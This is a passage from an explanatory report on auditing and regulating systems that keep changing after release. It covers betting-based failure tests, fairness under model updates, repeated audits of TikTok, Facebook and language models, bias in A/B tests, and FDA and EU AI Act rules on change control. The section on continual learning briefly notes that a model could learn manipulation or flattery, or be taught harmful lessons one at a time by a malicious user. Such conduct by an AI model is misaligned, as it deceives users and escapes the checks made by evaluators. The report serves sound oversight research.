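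A simple version for failure rates works as follows. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 3 percent. After each acceptable answer, the auditor multiplies the stake by 0.97, and after each failure by 1.97. If the true rate is exactly 3 percent, the average multiplier is

0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 1.97 = 1,

so the auditor can't expect to make a profit. In that case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the test runs. The auditor can therefore look after every answer and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20. This typically takes about 75 requests if the failure rate is 10 percent and about 600 if it is 5 percent.

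The guarantee also holds when the system changes during the test, as long as no state has a failure rate above 3 percent. An alarm is therefore evidence that at least one state exceeded that limit, but it does not show which state did or whether the fault is still there.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence about the current state. After 1,000 requests at a failure rate of 1 percent, the stake has typically shrunk to less than a ten-billionth of its starting value. If the rate then jumps to 10 percent, the alarm takes about 650 requests, compared with 75 for a new bet. The auditor can detect the change faster by starting a new bet at regular intervals, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten bets, the auditor must raise the threshold from 20 to 200 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent.

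An auditor needs to know how fast a system can change to infer anything about its current state from a stream of past results. Ceross and Zhu mention a method by Henzinger and colleagues, also from 2023, that calculates running bounds on the current disparity between groups. The user must specify how the system's interactions relate to changes in each group, which is the same kind of knowledge as d.

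### Comparing the updated model with its ancestor

If the operator kept the original model, an auditor can run both it and the updated model on the same new cases to separate the effect of the updates from changes in the world. Ceross and Zhu studied how reliably such comparisons show whether updating has narrowed the gap in error rates between two groups.

For each period t, let g(u,t) be the gap between the groups under the updated model and g(f,t) the gap under the frozen one. For T periods, the average change is

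D = (1/T) Σ (|g(u,t)| − |g(f,t)|).

Suppose a frozen medical model detects a disease in 80 percent of the patients who have it in one group and 72 percent in another. The updated model detects it in 81 percent and 76 percent. The gap between the groups has fallen from 8 points to 5, a change of −3 points for this period.

Ceross and Zhu simulated the histories of simple models so that they could compare each audit's conclusion with the true change. In one setting, they audited each of 20 ten-period histories 100 times, with 1,250 cases per period. An audit was conclusive if its 95 percent interval for D showed a fall of more than half a point, a rise of more than half a point, or a change of no more than half a point in either direction.

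The intervals were calculated in two standard ways. Both start by drawing many new samples from the audit's own cases and calculating D for each. The percentile method takes the range from L to U that contains the middle 95 percent of these results. The basic method flips this range around the original estimate D̂, which gives an interval of the same width from 2D̂ − U to 2D̂ − L.

| Result in 2,000 audits | Percentile method | Basic method |
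|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic method gave almost five times as many correct conclusions, but 10.3 percent of its conclusive audits were wrong, compared with 3.7 percent for the other method. Thirteen of the errors were false findings that updating had narrowed the gap. In one audit, the estimate was a fall of 1.9 points when the gap had grown by 2.1 points. A company that tried both methods and reported the one with a definite answer could therefore mislead its customers without altering any data. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the method and the margin before seeing the results.

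Some of the errors come from ignoring which group has the higher rate. If the true gap is zero, chance will make it look positive in some samples and negative in others. Once the auditor takes absolute values, these chance differences no longer cancel. In one example, the frozen model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the average estimate of the increase is only 3.05 points. Auditing more periods of the same size narrows the interval around the estimate but doesn't remove this bias.

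Even a correct value of D describes the updating process over the whole period rather than the current state. D can be negative even if the gap widened in the latest period. The gap can also narrow because the model got worse for the group it used to serve better. Ceross and Zhu therefore ask auditors to report each group's error rates as well as the gap.

The measured effect of an update also depends on the choice of population. In an example based on US census data, updating narrowed the average gap in false positives by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represented. The models and their predictions were the same in both calculations.

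These simulations used only simple models and completed histories, so the error rates may differ for other systems. The comparison also requires new cases with known outcomes that the operator has never used to train the system or decide on an update. A company that trains on all its feedback would have to set some aside.

### Working out which updates preserve a property

An auditor can also determine in advance which updates would leave the tested property unchanged. Ajarra and Basu (2026) develop a theory for this in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*. They mainly study statistical parity, the difference between the shares of two groups that receive a positive decision. If a bank approves 60 percent of male applicants and 55 percent of female applicants, the difference is 5 percentage points.

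In their set-up, the auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions but does not know what kind of model made them. The owner then announces a class of models, F, from which it wants to choose a replacement. The auditor looks for the prospect class, the members of F that preserve the property:

P = {f in F : |μ(f) − μ(f*)| ≤ ε}.

Here μ(f) is the parity difference of model f, f* is the model in F whose parity difference is closest to the current model's, and ε is the tolerance. If the current model has a difference of 5 points, F contains a model with exactly that difference, and the tolerance is 1 point, the bank could switch to any model in F with a difference between 4 and 6 points.

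An earlier method from 2022 allowed an update only if the new model gave the same answers on a chosen set of test cases. Ajarra and Basu object that this rules out almost any meaningful update, because a model that gives the same answers on all those cases is nearly the same model. Their condition allows the bank to change many individual decisions as long as the difference between the groups stays about the same.

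The number of examples the auditor needs depends on how many different ways the models in F can treat the two groups. Ajarra and Basu measure this with a new quantity, the SP dimension. For example, rules that draw a straight line between approvals and refusals can sort three suitably placed applicants in eight ways. If two applicants belong to one group and one to the other, Ajarra and Basu count only five of these ways as distinct in how they treat the groups. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of this count, about 2.3, whereas the usual measure of a model class's complexity would be 3.

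To find one model that preserves the property, the auditor needs a number of examples at least proportional to the SP dimension divided by ε², so halving the tolerance ε requires about four times as many. Finding every such model is harder. If there is no limit on the patterns that models in F can fit, neither task is possible. Real models avoid this extreme because they have a finite number of weights, but auditing a large neural network could still require an impractical number of examples.

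In experiments, Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). In their results table, the estimated parity difference with 1,000 examples is off by 2.3 points for the COMPAS data on defendants and by 0.8 points for data on school pupils. According to the text, however, the error for the accepted models is below half a point. Checking the models took only a few milliseconds.

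This approach would suit a bank that replaces its model once a year. If a system changes every minute, its owner would have to show that the update rule can only produce members of the prospect class, or check each state as it appears. The prospect class can also become outdated. If next year's applicants differ from this year's, the same model may approve different shares of each group. Even if the difference in approval rates stays at 5 points after an update, the model may refuse people it would previously have approved, so a parity result doesn't carry over to individual decisions.

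### Testing courses of use

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop concentrating on the version a company releases, and study how the system changes over a course of use. They distinguish three levels of continual learning:

- At level 1, the system adapts within one session because earlier messages stay in its context. This effect ends with the session.
- At level 2, it also writes to a store that lasts between sessions, as an agent with a memory does.
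- At level 3, experience changes its weights or other internal parameters.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every change ideal but infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns often and separately for each user.

One proposal involves two tools. The first is a sandbox in which evaluators run many copies of a system through long series of sessions with scripted or simulated users. At intervals, they pause the learning and test what each copy can do and how it tends to behave. For example, they could measure how often months of ordinary programming work make an assistant more likely to write harmful code. The second tool is a monitor trained on the histories from the sandbox. It would use a live system's current state and next inputs to forecast whether the system's behaviour is heading towards a problem.

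A sandbox result describes the update process over a range of possible uses, so it can cover states that do not exist yet, but obtaining it requires many trials. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an outcome that affects one course of use in 1,000, evaluators need to simulate about 3,000 courses. Testing each course at ten points, with 1,520 requests at each point, would take 45.6 million trials, but evaluators could do this once for each version of the update process instead of repeating it for every user and every update.

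Simulated courses may not resemble real ones, which is the harder problem. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that evaluators could create a memory as large as one an agent builds up over months, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in it. For example, an agent may have saved a note because of a mistake in April, which led to a new habit in May and a conversation about that habit in June.

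The post also explains why old test results become weaker evidence. At present, safety training and testing come last, after the model has acquired most of its abilities. If the model keeps learning in use, what it encounters there will shape it after that training and testing. It may learn harmful material that the developer removed from its original training data. Its later training aims to make it do well at its job, which may reward manipulation in sales or flattery in customer service. A malicious user could also teach it harmful lessons one at a time, which are harder to detect than a complete dataset.

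This problem is more serious the further the system can move from the state that evaluators tested. According to the post, the risks are much greater when the system can change without limit and people cannot read what it has learned. The post expresses cautious optimism that tests before release will still be useful for agents whose learning is limited and stored as text. That optimism seems justified only if someone also checks the notes, given how much notes alone have changed agents' behaviour in experiments. Continual learning could also help, according to the post, because developers could correct a fault soon after it appears in use.

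Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two ways their proposals could fail. One is that the system may be chaotic. Forecasts assume that similar states with similar experiences will develop similarly, but in a chaotic system tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. The repeated training runs described earlier suggest this could happen, since they differed only in rounding but produced models that refused different requests.

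A system may also settle into one of several stable patterns, only some of which appear in the sandbox. The song recommender with a threshold of 0.3 behaves this way, since a song that falls below the threshold never comes back. If the simulated listeners all played the song first, evaluators might never see it disappear. Even many harmless test runs therefore cannot rule out a bad pattern, although a single bad run is enough to prove that one exists.

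Pacchiardi and colleagues do not know how common these problems are, and suggest studying today's systems first to find out. They also want developers to choose forms of learning that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings two different states closer together when they receive the same data. The one-weight model has such a rule, because each update halves the gap between two runs. Its state is therefore easy to predict from recent events, but it can still move far from the state that an auditor tested. To prevent that, developers would have to limit how much a system can learn before its next test, or pause and reverse its learning when the forecasts become unreliable.

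## What repeated audits and live experiments found

Some researchers have tested a live system more than once, or while its operator was changing it. If two results differ, the cause may be a change in the system, the content it chooses from, its users' behaviour or the researchers' way of measuring. Telling these causes apart depends largely on which records people kept.

### Repeating the audits of TikTok

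In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two earlier audits of TikTok's For You feed, one by Boeker and Urman and one by Vombatkere and colleagues. Both had used automated accounts to test which actions most affect the videos TikTok recommends. They ran the new tests in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's.

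For each test, the team created two new accounts and ran them at the same time. One was a control, and the other differed from it in a single respect, such as its country, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked videos or followed creators. Each account went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, held about a day apart. The team also ran two accounts that behaved identically, to see how much their feeds would differ anyway.

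The whole effort took about nine person-months. The published code for one of the old audits lacked essential parts, and the link to the code for the other no longer worked. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the study, which broke the team's software. The company banned five of the accounts towards the end of the tests and another 15 afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team had to drop Italy from the study. Some of the old accounts had followed a sports event held that year, so the team had to give the new accounts other interests.

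Some of the findings had changed and others had not.

| Question | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which action affects the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching a video for longer |
| Does it matter how long a user watches? | Little difference beyond 75% of the video | Strong effect at four times the video's length |
| How similar are the feeds of accounts that behave alike? | 35% | About 10% |
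| How many recommended videos match the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

The answer to the first question depends on the metric. As TikTok learns a user's tastes, it tends to show more specialised videos with fewer plays, so falling play counts can be a sign of personalisation. By this measure, watching random videos for longer had no personalising effect. Play counts fell by 2 percent between the first and last 125 videos, compared with 38 percent for the controls. Liking videos or following creators at random seemed to have a large effect. Play counts fell by 67 percent, compared with 18 percent for the controls. But when Mosnar and colleagues compared the videos' hashtags, watching for longer was the only action that made an account's feed less like its control's, and random likes made the two feeds more alike.

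Even for the same videos, location looked decisive under a strict measure of hashtag similarity and moderately important under a lenient one. If two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two, the strict measure rates them 20 percent similar, while the lenient one counts them as a complete match because they share at least one. By the strict measure, control accounts in the United States had feeds that were 25 to 38 percent similar, and the figure for most accounts in other countries was about a tenth of that. By the lenient measure, the figures were 80 to 90 percent and about 65 percent.

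The team repeated four of the tests with new accounts shortly afterwards and reached the same conclusions. This makes chance a less likely explanation for the changes since the earlier audits, though most of the other tests relied on a single pair of accounts. The repeated tests do not show that TikTok changed its recommender.

After the tests, Mosnar and colleagues used their GDPR rights to request TikTok's data on the accounts, which suggested another explanation. The watch histories matched the team's own logs almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary people who used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Following may therefore have had less effect in 2025 because the website did not send follows to the recommender. The old method may also have hidden the effect of watching, since some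 accounts had watched a smaller share of a video's length when it matched their interests.

If the earlier auditors had published the lists of videos their accounts saw, the new team could have applied the same metrics to both periods and ruled out the choice of metric as the reason the results differed. Data exports from the old accounts would have shown whether TikTok had registered their likes and follows. Auditors would need a saved copy of the old recommender to separate the effects of changes to it from the effects of changes in the videos or in other users' behaviour, and only TikTok could have kept one. Mosnar and colleagues have published their code and data, so the next auditors can at least recalculate the 2025 results.

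### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

An auditor who studies real users with the company's cooperation can avoid many of these problems, but the system may still change during the study. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group of consenting users saw posts in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept the usual algorithmic feed.

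Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly over the three months. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, which suggested that the algorithm protected people from misinformation.

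But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the Facebook feed during the experiment, as emergency measures to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. The article on the experiment did not report these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links from over a thousand outlets, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

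The two percentages have different bases, so subtracting 24 from 40.9 would not give the effect of the ordinary algorithm. Suppose untrustworthy content made up 10 percent of the chronological feed and therefore 5.91 percent of the algorithmic one. If the emergency measures had lowered the algorithmic share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the share without them would have been 5.91/0.76, or 7.8 percent, which is 22 percent below the chronological feed's share. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after 3 November. If people viewed the same amount of content every day, the corrected difference is about 32 percent. Both estimates assume that the measures caused the whole fall and did not affect the chronological feed.

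These assumptions are uncertain because Bagchi and colleagues compared different periods, and the news and people's interest in it also changed between them. They note that a surge in false stories about the election could have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two studies also define untrustworthy content differently: Bagchi and colleagues use an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues count any post by a user with two or more reports against them. The abstract of the letter as published in *Science*, also titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, is more definite, saying the measures were shown to reduce misinformation in the experiment's control group. The 24 percent figure is weaker evidence than this implies, because it comes from Facebook users in general.

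Guess and colleagues had written in their article that their results might have been different if Facebook had ranked posts another way. This caveat is correct, but readers could not tell from it that Facebook had changed its ranking during the study. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later response to two members of the original team, objects that none of the project's publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

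This criticism does not invalidate the central comparison. The researchers assigned users at random and observed both groups over the same months, so neither the election news nor differences between users can explain why the feeds differed. The experiment therefore shows how a chronological feed compared with the feed Facebook was running at the time, including its emergency measures. The finding that attitudes did not change significantly is also valid for that comparison. It is much less certain that Facebook's ordinary algorithm reduces misinformation by 40.9 percent, or that switching to a chronological feed in a normal year would leave attitudes unchanged.

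A third group of users, kept on the September version of the algorithm, would have shown the effect of the emergency measures directly. Meta could also have saved that version along with the posts available to each user, so that researchers could rank November's posts with September's algorithm. At the very least, researchers needed a dated list of the 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues write that the public still doesn't know exactly when Meta made most of the changes or what those changes did.

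Another experiment is unlikely to settle the matter. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger argues that nobody will be able to replicate the project because it depended on unusually favourable circumstances at Meta.

### A fairness audit repeated after a year

Researchers who test a language model can hold the content fixed by sending the same text each time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, did this to audit how models treat startup founders. Each model read a pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The 216 profiles differed in the founder's gender, origin and university. Each model judged every profile 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls. Facchini made 248,400 calls in total, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

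The main measure was the advantage of attending Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua instead of one of three less prestigious universities. Facchini expressed it as

d = (average investment for elite graduates − average for the others)/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the investments. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 invested about €17,000 more in elite graduates on average, which gave a d of 0.47.

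When Facchini tried to repeat the audit a year later, three of the four original models were no longer available. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service used in the audit. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. Its elite premium was now 0.37, about four-fifths of the original. Its advantage for founders with French names over those with White American names had fallen from 0.30 to zero.

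The evidence that the overall pattern changed is stronger than the evidence that any single effect did. If every call counts as a separate observation, the fall in the elite premium is statistically significant. But the calls used only 36 founder names, and a model may have its own associations with each one. When Facchini treated the names as the units of observation, neither the fall in the elite premium nor any other single change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The change in the overall pattern was still significant in a joint test of all nine effects (p = 0.005).

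Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or altering the default settings. In product drift, the provider retires the model or puts a different one behind the name. On 8 October 2026, for instance, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in a changelog, but someone who read only the model's answers would not have known.

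It is unclear which kind of drift affected GPT-4.1. In the 2025 wave, Facchini's program did not save the model name the provider reported for each answer. Billing records support the identity of the other three models, but OpenAI's records no longer went back that far. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 produced the 2025 answers attributed to it is therefore that the program's code requested that model.

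Facchini had kept the full prompt files, and the 2025 and 2026 versions were identical byte for byte, which rules out a change in the pitch or the profiles. Real users can't explain the difference either, because the founders were invented and no call carried over information from an earlier one. The remaining explanations are a change at the provider or ordinary variation between runs. A third run of GPT-4.1, five weeks after the second, gave an elite premium of 0.38, so this model seemed stable over short periods.

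Other models varied more. The premium of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in those five weeks, although the reported model name stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium was 0.27 in the first half of a single run and 0.42 in the second. Facchini retested each model only once under the same conditions and so cannot say how large such swings usually are. Several runs on the same day and a record of the serving configuration with each answer would have helped. OpenAI could settle the question for GPT-4.1 if it had kept the weights and settings from both dates.

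An auditor could also miss a change by looking at only one outcome. DeepSeek's original model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in amounts shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have recorded an improvement.

Some findings were stable. Elite graduates had an advantage in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six pitches each and found a significant advantage in 33 of the 36 combinations. Testing several models from different providers may therefore reveal a bias that is likely to outlast any one model, even if its size must be measured again each time. Facchini developed this theory after collecting the first two waves of data, so their agreement is weaker evidence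 than a successful prediction would be.

Customers may have little time to arrange a new audit. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. OpenAI and Mistral promised six months but gave three for the models in the study. By comparison, New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

All these changes came from the providers' decisions. Facchini did not study online learning, and nothing in the results suggests that the models learned from the calls. The study is still relevant to systems that do learn, because their operators can also change the settings or replace the model. An auditor of such a system has to allow for these changes as well as for learning.

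### A/B tests in which both versions learn from the same data

Operators often judge an update with an A/B test, showing the old and new versions to two random groups of users and comparing the results. This method assumes that a user's result depends only on the version that user gets. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, points out that the assumption fails when one version learns from data the other produced.

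Suppose a music service's recommender, A, gets 10 plays per 100 recommendations. A new version, B, sometimes tries unknown songs, which lowers its total by one play per 100, but the hits it discovers improve later recommendations. If everyone used B, these discoveries would add four plays per 100, bringing the total to 13. If only half the listeners use B, the discoveries add two plays per 100 to every version that trains on them.

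| Test | A | B | Apparent effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same version | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Half use B, both versions train on all data | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Half use B, each version trains on its own data | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| One in ten use B, both versions train on all data | 10.4 | 9.4 | −1 |

With shared data, the test favours A, because A benefits from B's discoveries without paying for them. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias. If each version's data is equally useful to both versions, the error in the measured effect is approximately

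γ_A − γ_B,

where γ_A and γ_B are the benefits of training on A's or B's data when everyone uses that version. In the example, the error is 0 − 4, which turns a true gain of 3 into an apparent loss of 1.

Giving B to only a few users does not solve this, because it keeps A's result accurate but not B's. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform in which only 10 percent of users received the new treatment, so there was reason to expect little contamination of the control group. In the example, A does stay close to its true value of 10. But B scores 9.4 instead of the 13 it would score in a full launch, because so few users are finding new songs.

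Zheng and Zhao (2025), researchers at the gaming platform Roblox, describe this kind of error in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. They report that changes to the platform's ranking algorithm consistently brought larger gains after launch than in the tests before it. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in testing but a positive one after launch. Shared training data may not be the only reason, since creators also redesigned their thumbnails once the new format was in general use. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, so we cannot judge how much each cause contributed.

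Brennan and colleagues found more direct evidence in a large commercial recommender. Its operator gave some countries a version that promoted recently published content and kept the old version in others. People in the countries with the old version also began to watch more new content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those in countries with the new one. This would be expected if the old version had learned from the new version's data. Brennan and colleagues caution that comparing countries before and after a change is not rigorous proof.

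The most obvious remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data. In the example, the estimate then has the right sign but is only a third of the true gain, because B learns from half as many listeners. Another option is to assign whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to one version. This reduces the leak between versions but makes the result less precise, because there are fewer independent units to compare. A third is to give each version its own songs as well as its own listeners. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, all three methods reduced the error, but the best choice depended on the algorithms being tested.

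Another approach keeps the shared data but corrects for its origin. Si (2023) trains an additional model to estimate how likely each record is to come from one version or the other, and uses the estimates to weight the training data (*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*). When B trains, a record that B would rarely have produced counts for less. Brennan and colleagues object that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

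Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, tested a simpler correction on live advertising. In their system, a model picks an advertisement from a list and bids for the chance to show it. It gets a training record only if it wins the auction. Suppose the old model, A, produced a record by choosing one of K advertisements and bidding b_A. The new model, B, may train on that record only if

(number of ads B ranks higher)/K < k and max(b_A − b_B, 0)/b_A < l,

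where b_B is what B would have bid, and k and l are limits that the operator chooses. Suppose B ranks nine of 30 advertisements above the one A chose, and would have bid €0.80 where A bid €1. The two values are 0.3 and 0.2. With both limits at 0.5, B keeps the record. A stricter rule might discard it because B's lower bid might have lost the auction.

To test this, Oh and colleagues first let B serve all the traffic for two days and learn only from its own records, which gave them a reference model free of A's influence. For the next two days, A and B each served half the traffic. The team then trained four new versions of B on different selections of these mixed records. To compare them, the team had the four versions and the reference each serve a fifth of the traffic for three days. A good method should come close to the reference, so a lower cost per click doesn't count as success if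 the reference's cost is higher.

| Training data | Cost per click (local currency) | Share of ads clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 19.58 | 1.19% |
| All records from A and B | 9.73 | 3.13% |
| Only B's records | 10.74 | 2.58% |
| B's records, plus A's where B would have bid at least as much | 20.02 | 1.97% |
| B's records, plus A's within both limits of 0.5 | 24.94 | 0.79% |

Both filtered versions came closer to the reference than the version trained on all records, but the experiment covered only one advertiser on one exchange. The 95 percent intervals for cost per click overlap, running from 13.33 to 32.16 for the reference and from 5.95 to 20.08 for the version trained on all records. The interval for one of the filtered versions reaches 131.49.

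The result for the version trained on B's own records also makes the cause uncertain. A's influence cannot explain why this version was almost as far from the reference as the one that used everything, because it never trained on A's data. It had only half the traffic to learn from, and its records came from different days than the reference's, when the advertisements and users may have been different. Either the smaller amount of data or the different days could also account for part of the difference in the other versions.

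The simulation gives clearer support for filtering. Over ten runs, the average distance from the reference's choices was 6.61 with all the data, 0.80 with only B's records and 0.51 with the best filter, which kept about a fifth of A's records. The choice of advertisement mattered much more than the bid in the simulation, but in the live test the filter on bids alone came closest on cost. An operator would therefore have to find suitable filter limits for each system. Oh and colleagues' method for doing this requires B to serve all the traffic for a while, which an operator may be reluctant to allow before knowing whether B performs well.

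To check an A/B test afterwards, an auditor needs a label on every training record showing which version made the recommendation. With these labels and the starting states of both versions, the operator can retrain each version separately and see how much the shared data affected the result. Applying the filter also requires the list of candidates for each request and a copy of B that can rank them. If the operator mixed the records without labelling them, an auditor may be unable to tell whether A did well because of its own design or because it had learned from B, even though random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable at the start and running both versions at once exposes the groups to the same news and trends.

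## Approving the update process instead of each new state

A company that retrains a model every five hours can release 1,752 versions a year, and no regulator could certify them all. A regulator could instead approve the process the company uses to make new versions. Food inspectors similarly approve a cannery's process because they can't open every tin.

### What the approval has to cover

An approved process consists of an update rule, limits on what the rule may change and which data it may use, and an update gate, a test that each new state must pass before users get it. If C is the candidate that the rule produces from the current state S(t) and the new data, then

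S(t+1) = C if C passes the gate, and S(t) if it does not.

If the first state is acceptable and the gate never passes an unacceptable one, every later state is acceptable too, however many updates there are. An auditor who had established both conditions could vouch for states that don't exist yet. The company could also correct a fault the same day instead of waiting for a new certificate.

This argument has three premises:

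- **The rule is fixed.** The company keeps using the procedure that the auditor examined.
- **The inputs are bounded.** New data comes from the sources and the kinds of users that the approval covers.
- **The gate detects harm.** Its tests cover the ways in which an update could make the system unacceptable.

If the gate were perfect, the other two premises would be unnecessary. Real gates miss some faults, so the expected number of harmful states that reach users is

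N × h × m,

where N is the number of candidates, h is the share of them that are harmful, and m is the share of harmful candidates that the gate misses. With 1,752 candidates a year, of which 1 percent are harmful, a gate that misses one harmful candidate in ten lets through about 1.8 a year. An auditor can estimate h and m from past updates, but if the company changes the rule or its sources of data, those estimates may no longer apply.

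### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of ContaCT, a program that alerts a specialist when a brain scan suggests a blocked artery. It detected 87 percent of blockages and correctly cleared 89 percent of scans without one. Its maker might later want to train it on more scans, but under the traditional approach a significant change required another application to the FDA.

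In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

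1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often updates will happen, and whether software or people will carry them out. It also specifies whether all devices will change in the same way or each hospital's device will adapt separately.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance.
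3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

For a program like ContaCT, a plan might cover retraining on more scans of the same type, or accepting scans from another manufacturer's scanner. It could not cover a change of intended use, such as looking for tumours. The FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

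This gives considerable support to the premises about the rule and its inputs. A manufacturer that wants to change the plan generally needs a new authorisation. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Section 515C and these prohibitions are binding, although the guidance is not.

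It is less clear how well the approach suits a device that learns continuously. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but notes that they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them. Most of the plans it had reviewed by 2024 were for machine learning, which includes models that people retrain by hand. A company could hardly list every way a model might change as it learns from each patient, so its plan would have to describe permitted ranges, such as a detection rate of at least 85 percent.

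The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), calls for the same three kinds of information. The idea is also spreading to other countries. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans. FDA (2026) has asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

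### Changes fixed in advance under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

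Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that documentation to explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

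Suppose a bank's documentation provides for monthly retraining on repayment data from its French customers, with a limit of 2 percentage points on the difference in error rates between men and women. The bank can then retrain every month without a new assessment. Training on applications from another country, which the documentation does not mention, requires a new assessment if the change affects compliance. Using the credit scores to set insurance premiums also requires one, because that is a new purpose.

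Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also mitigate any loops that remain. The bank has such a loop, because applicants it wrongly refuses produce no repayment data that could correct the mistake.

These articles create a legal basis for approving a process, but they set no limit on how much worse an update may be or how far small declines may add up, and they do not specify which earlier version to compare an update with. The Act also relies more on the company's own judgement than the American system does. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A bank could therefore write the plan, set the limits and judge them adequate before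 any outsider reads them.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, a provider that follows Article 43(4) does so voluntarily.

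### How approved updates can add up to a decline

Even if a company follows its plan exactly, its system can get steadily worse. If the gate allows each version to be up to 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the last, accuracy can fall by 10 points over twenty updates, for example from 90 to 80 percent, even though every update passed the gate.

Feng and colleagues call this decline bio-creep, a term from drug research. In a non-inferiority trial, a new drug passes if it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared with the most recently approved one, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. The risk is greater for software because companies can change it easily.

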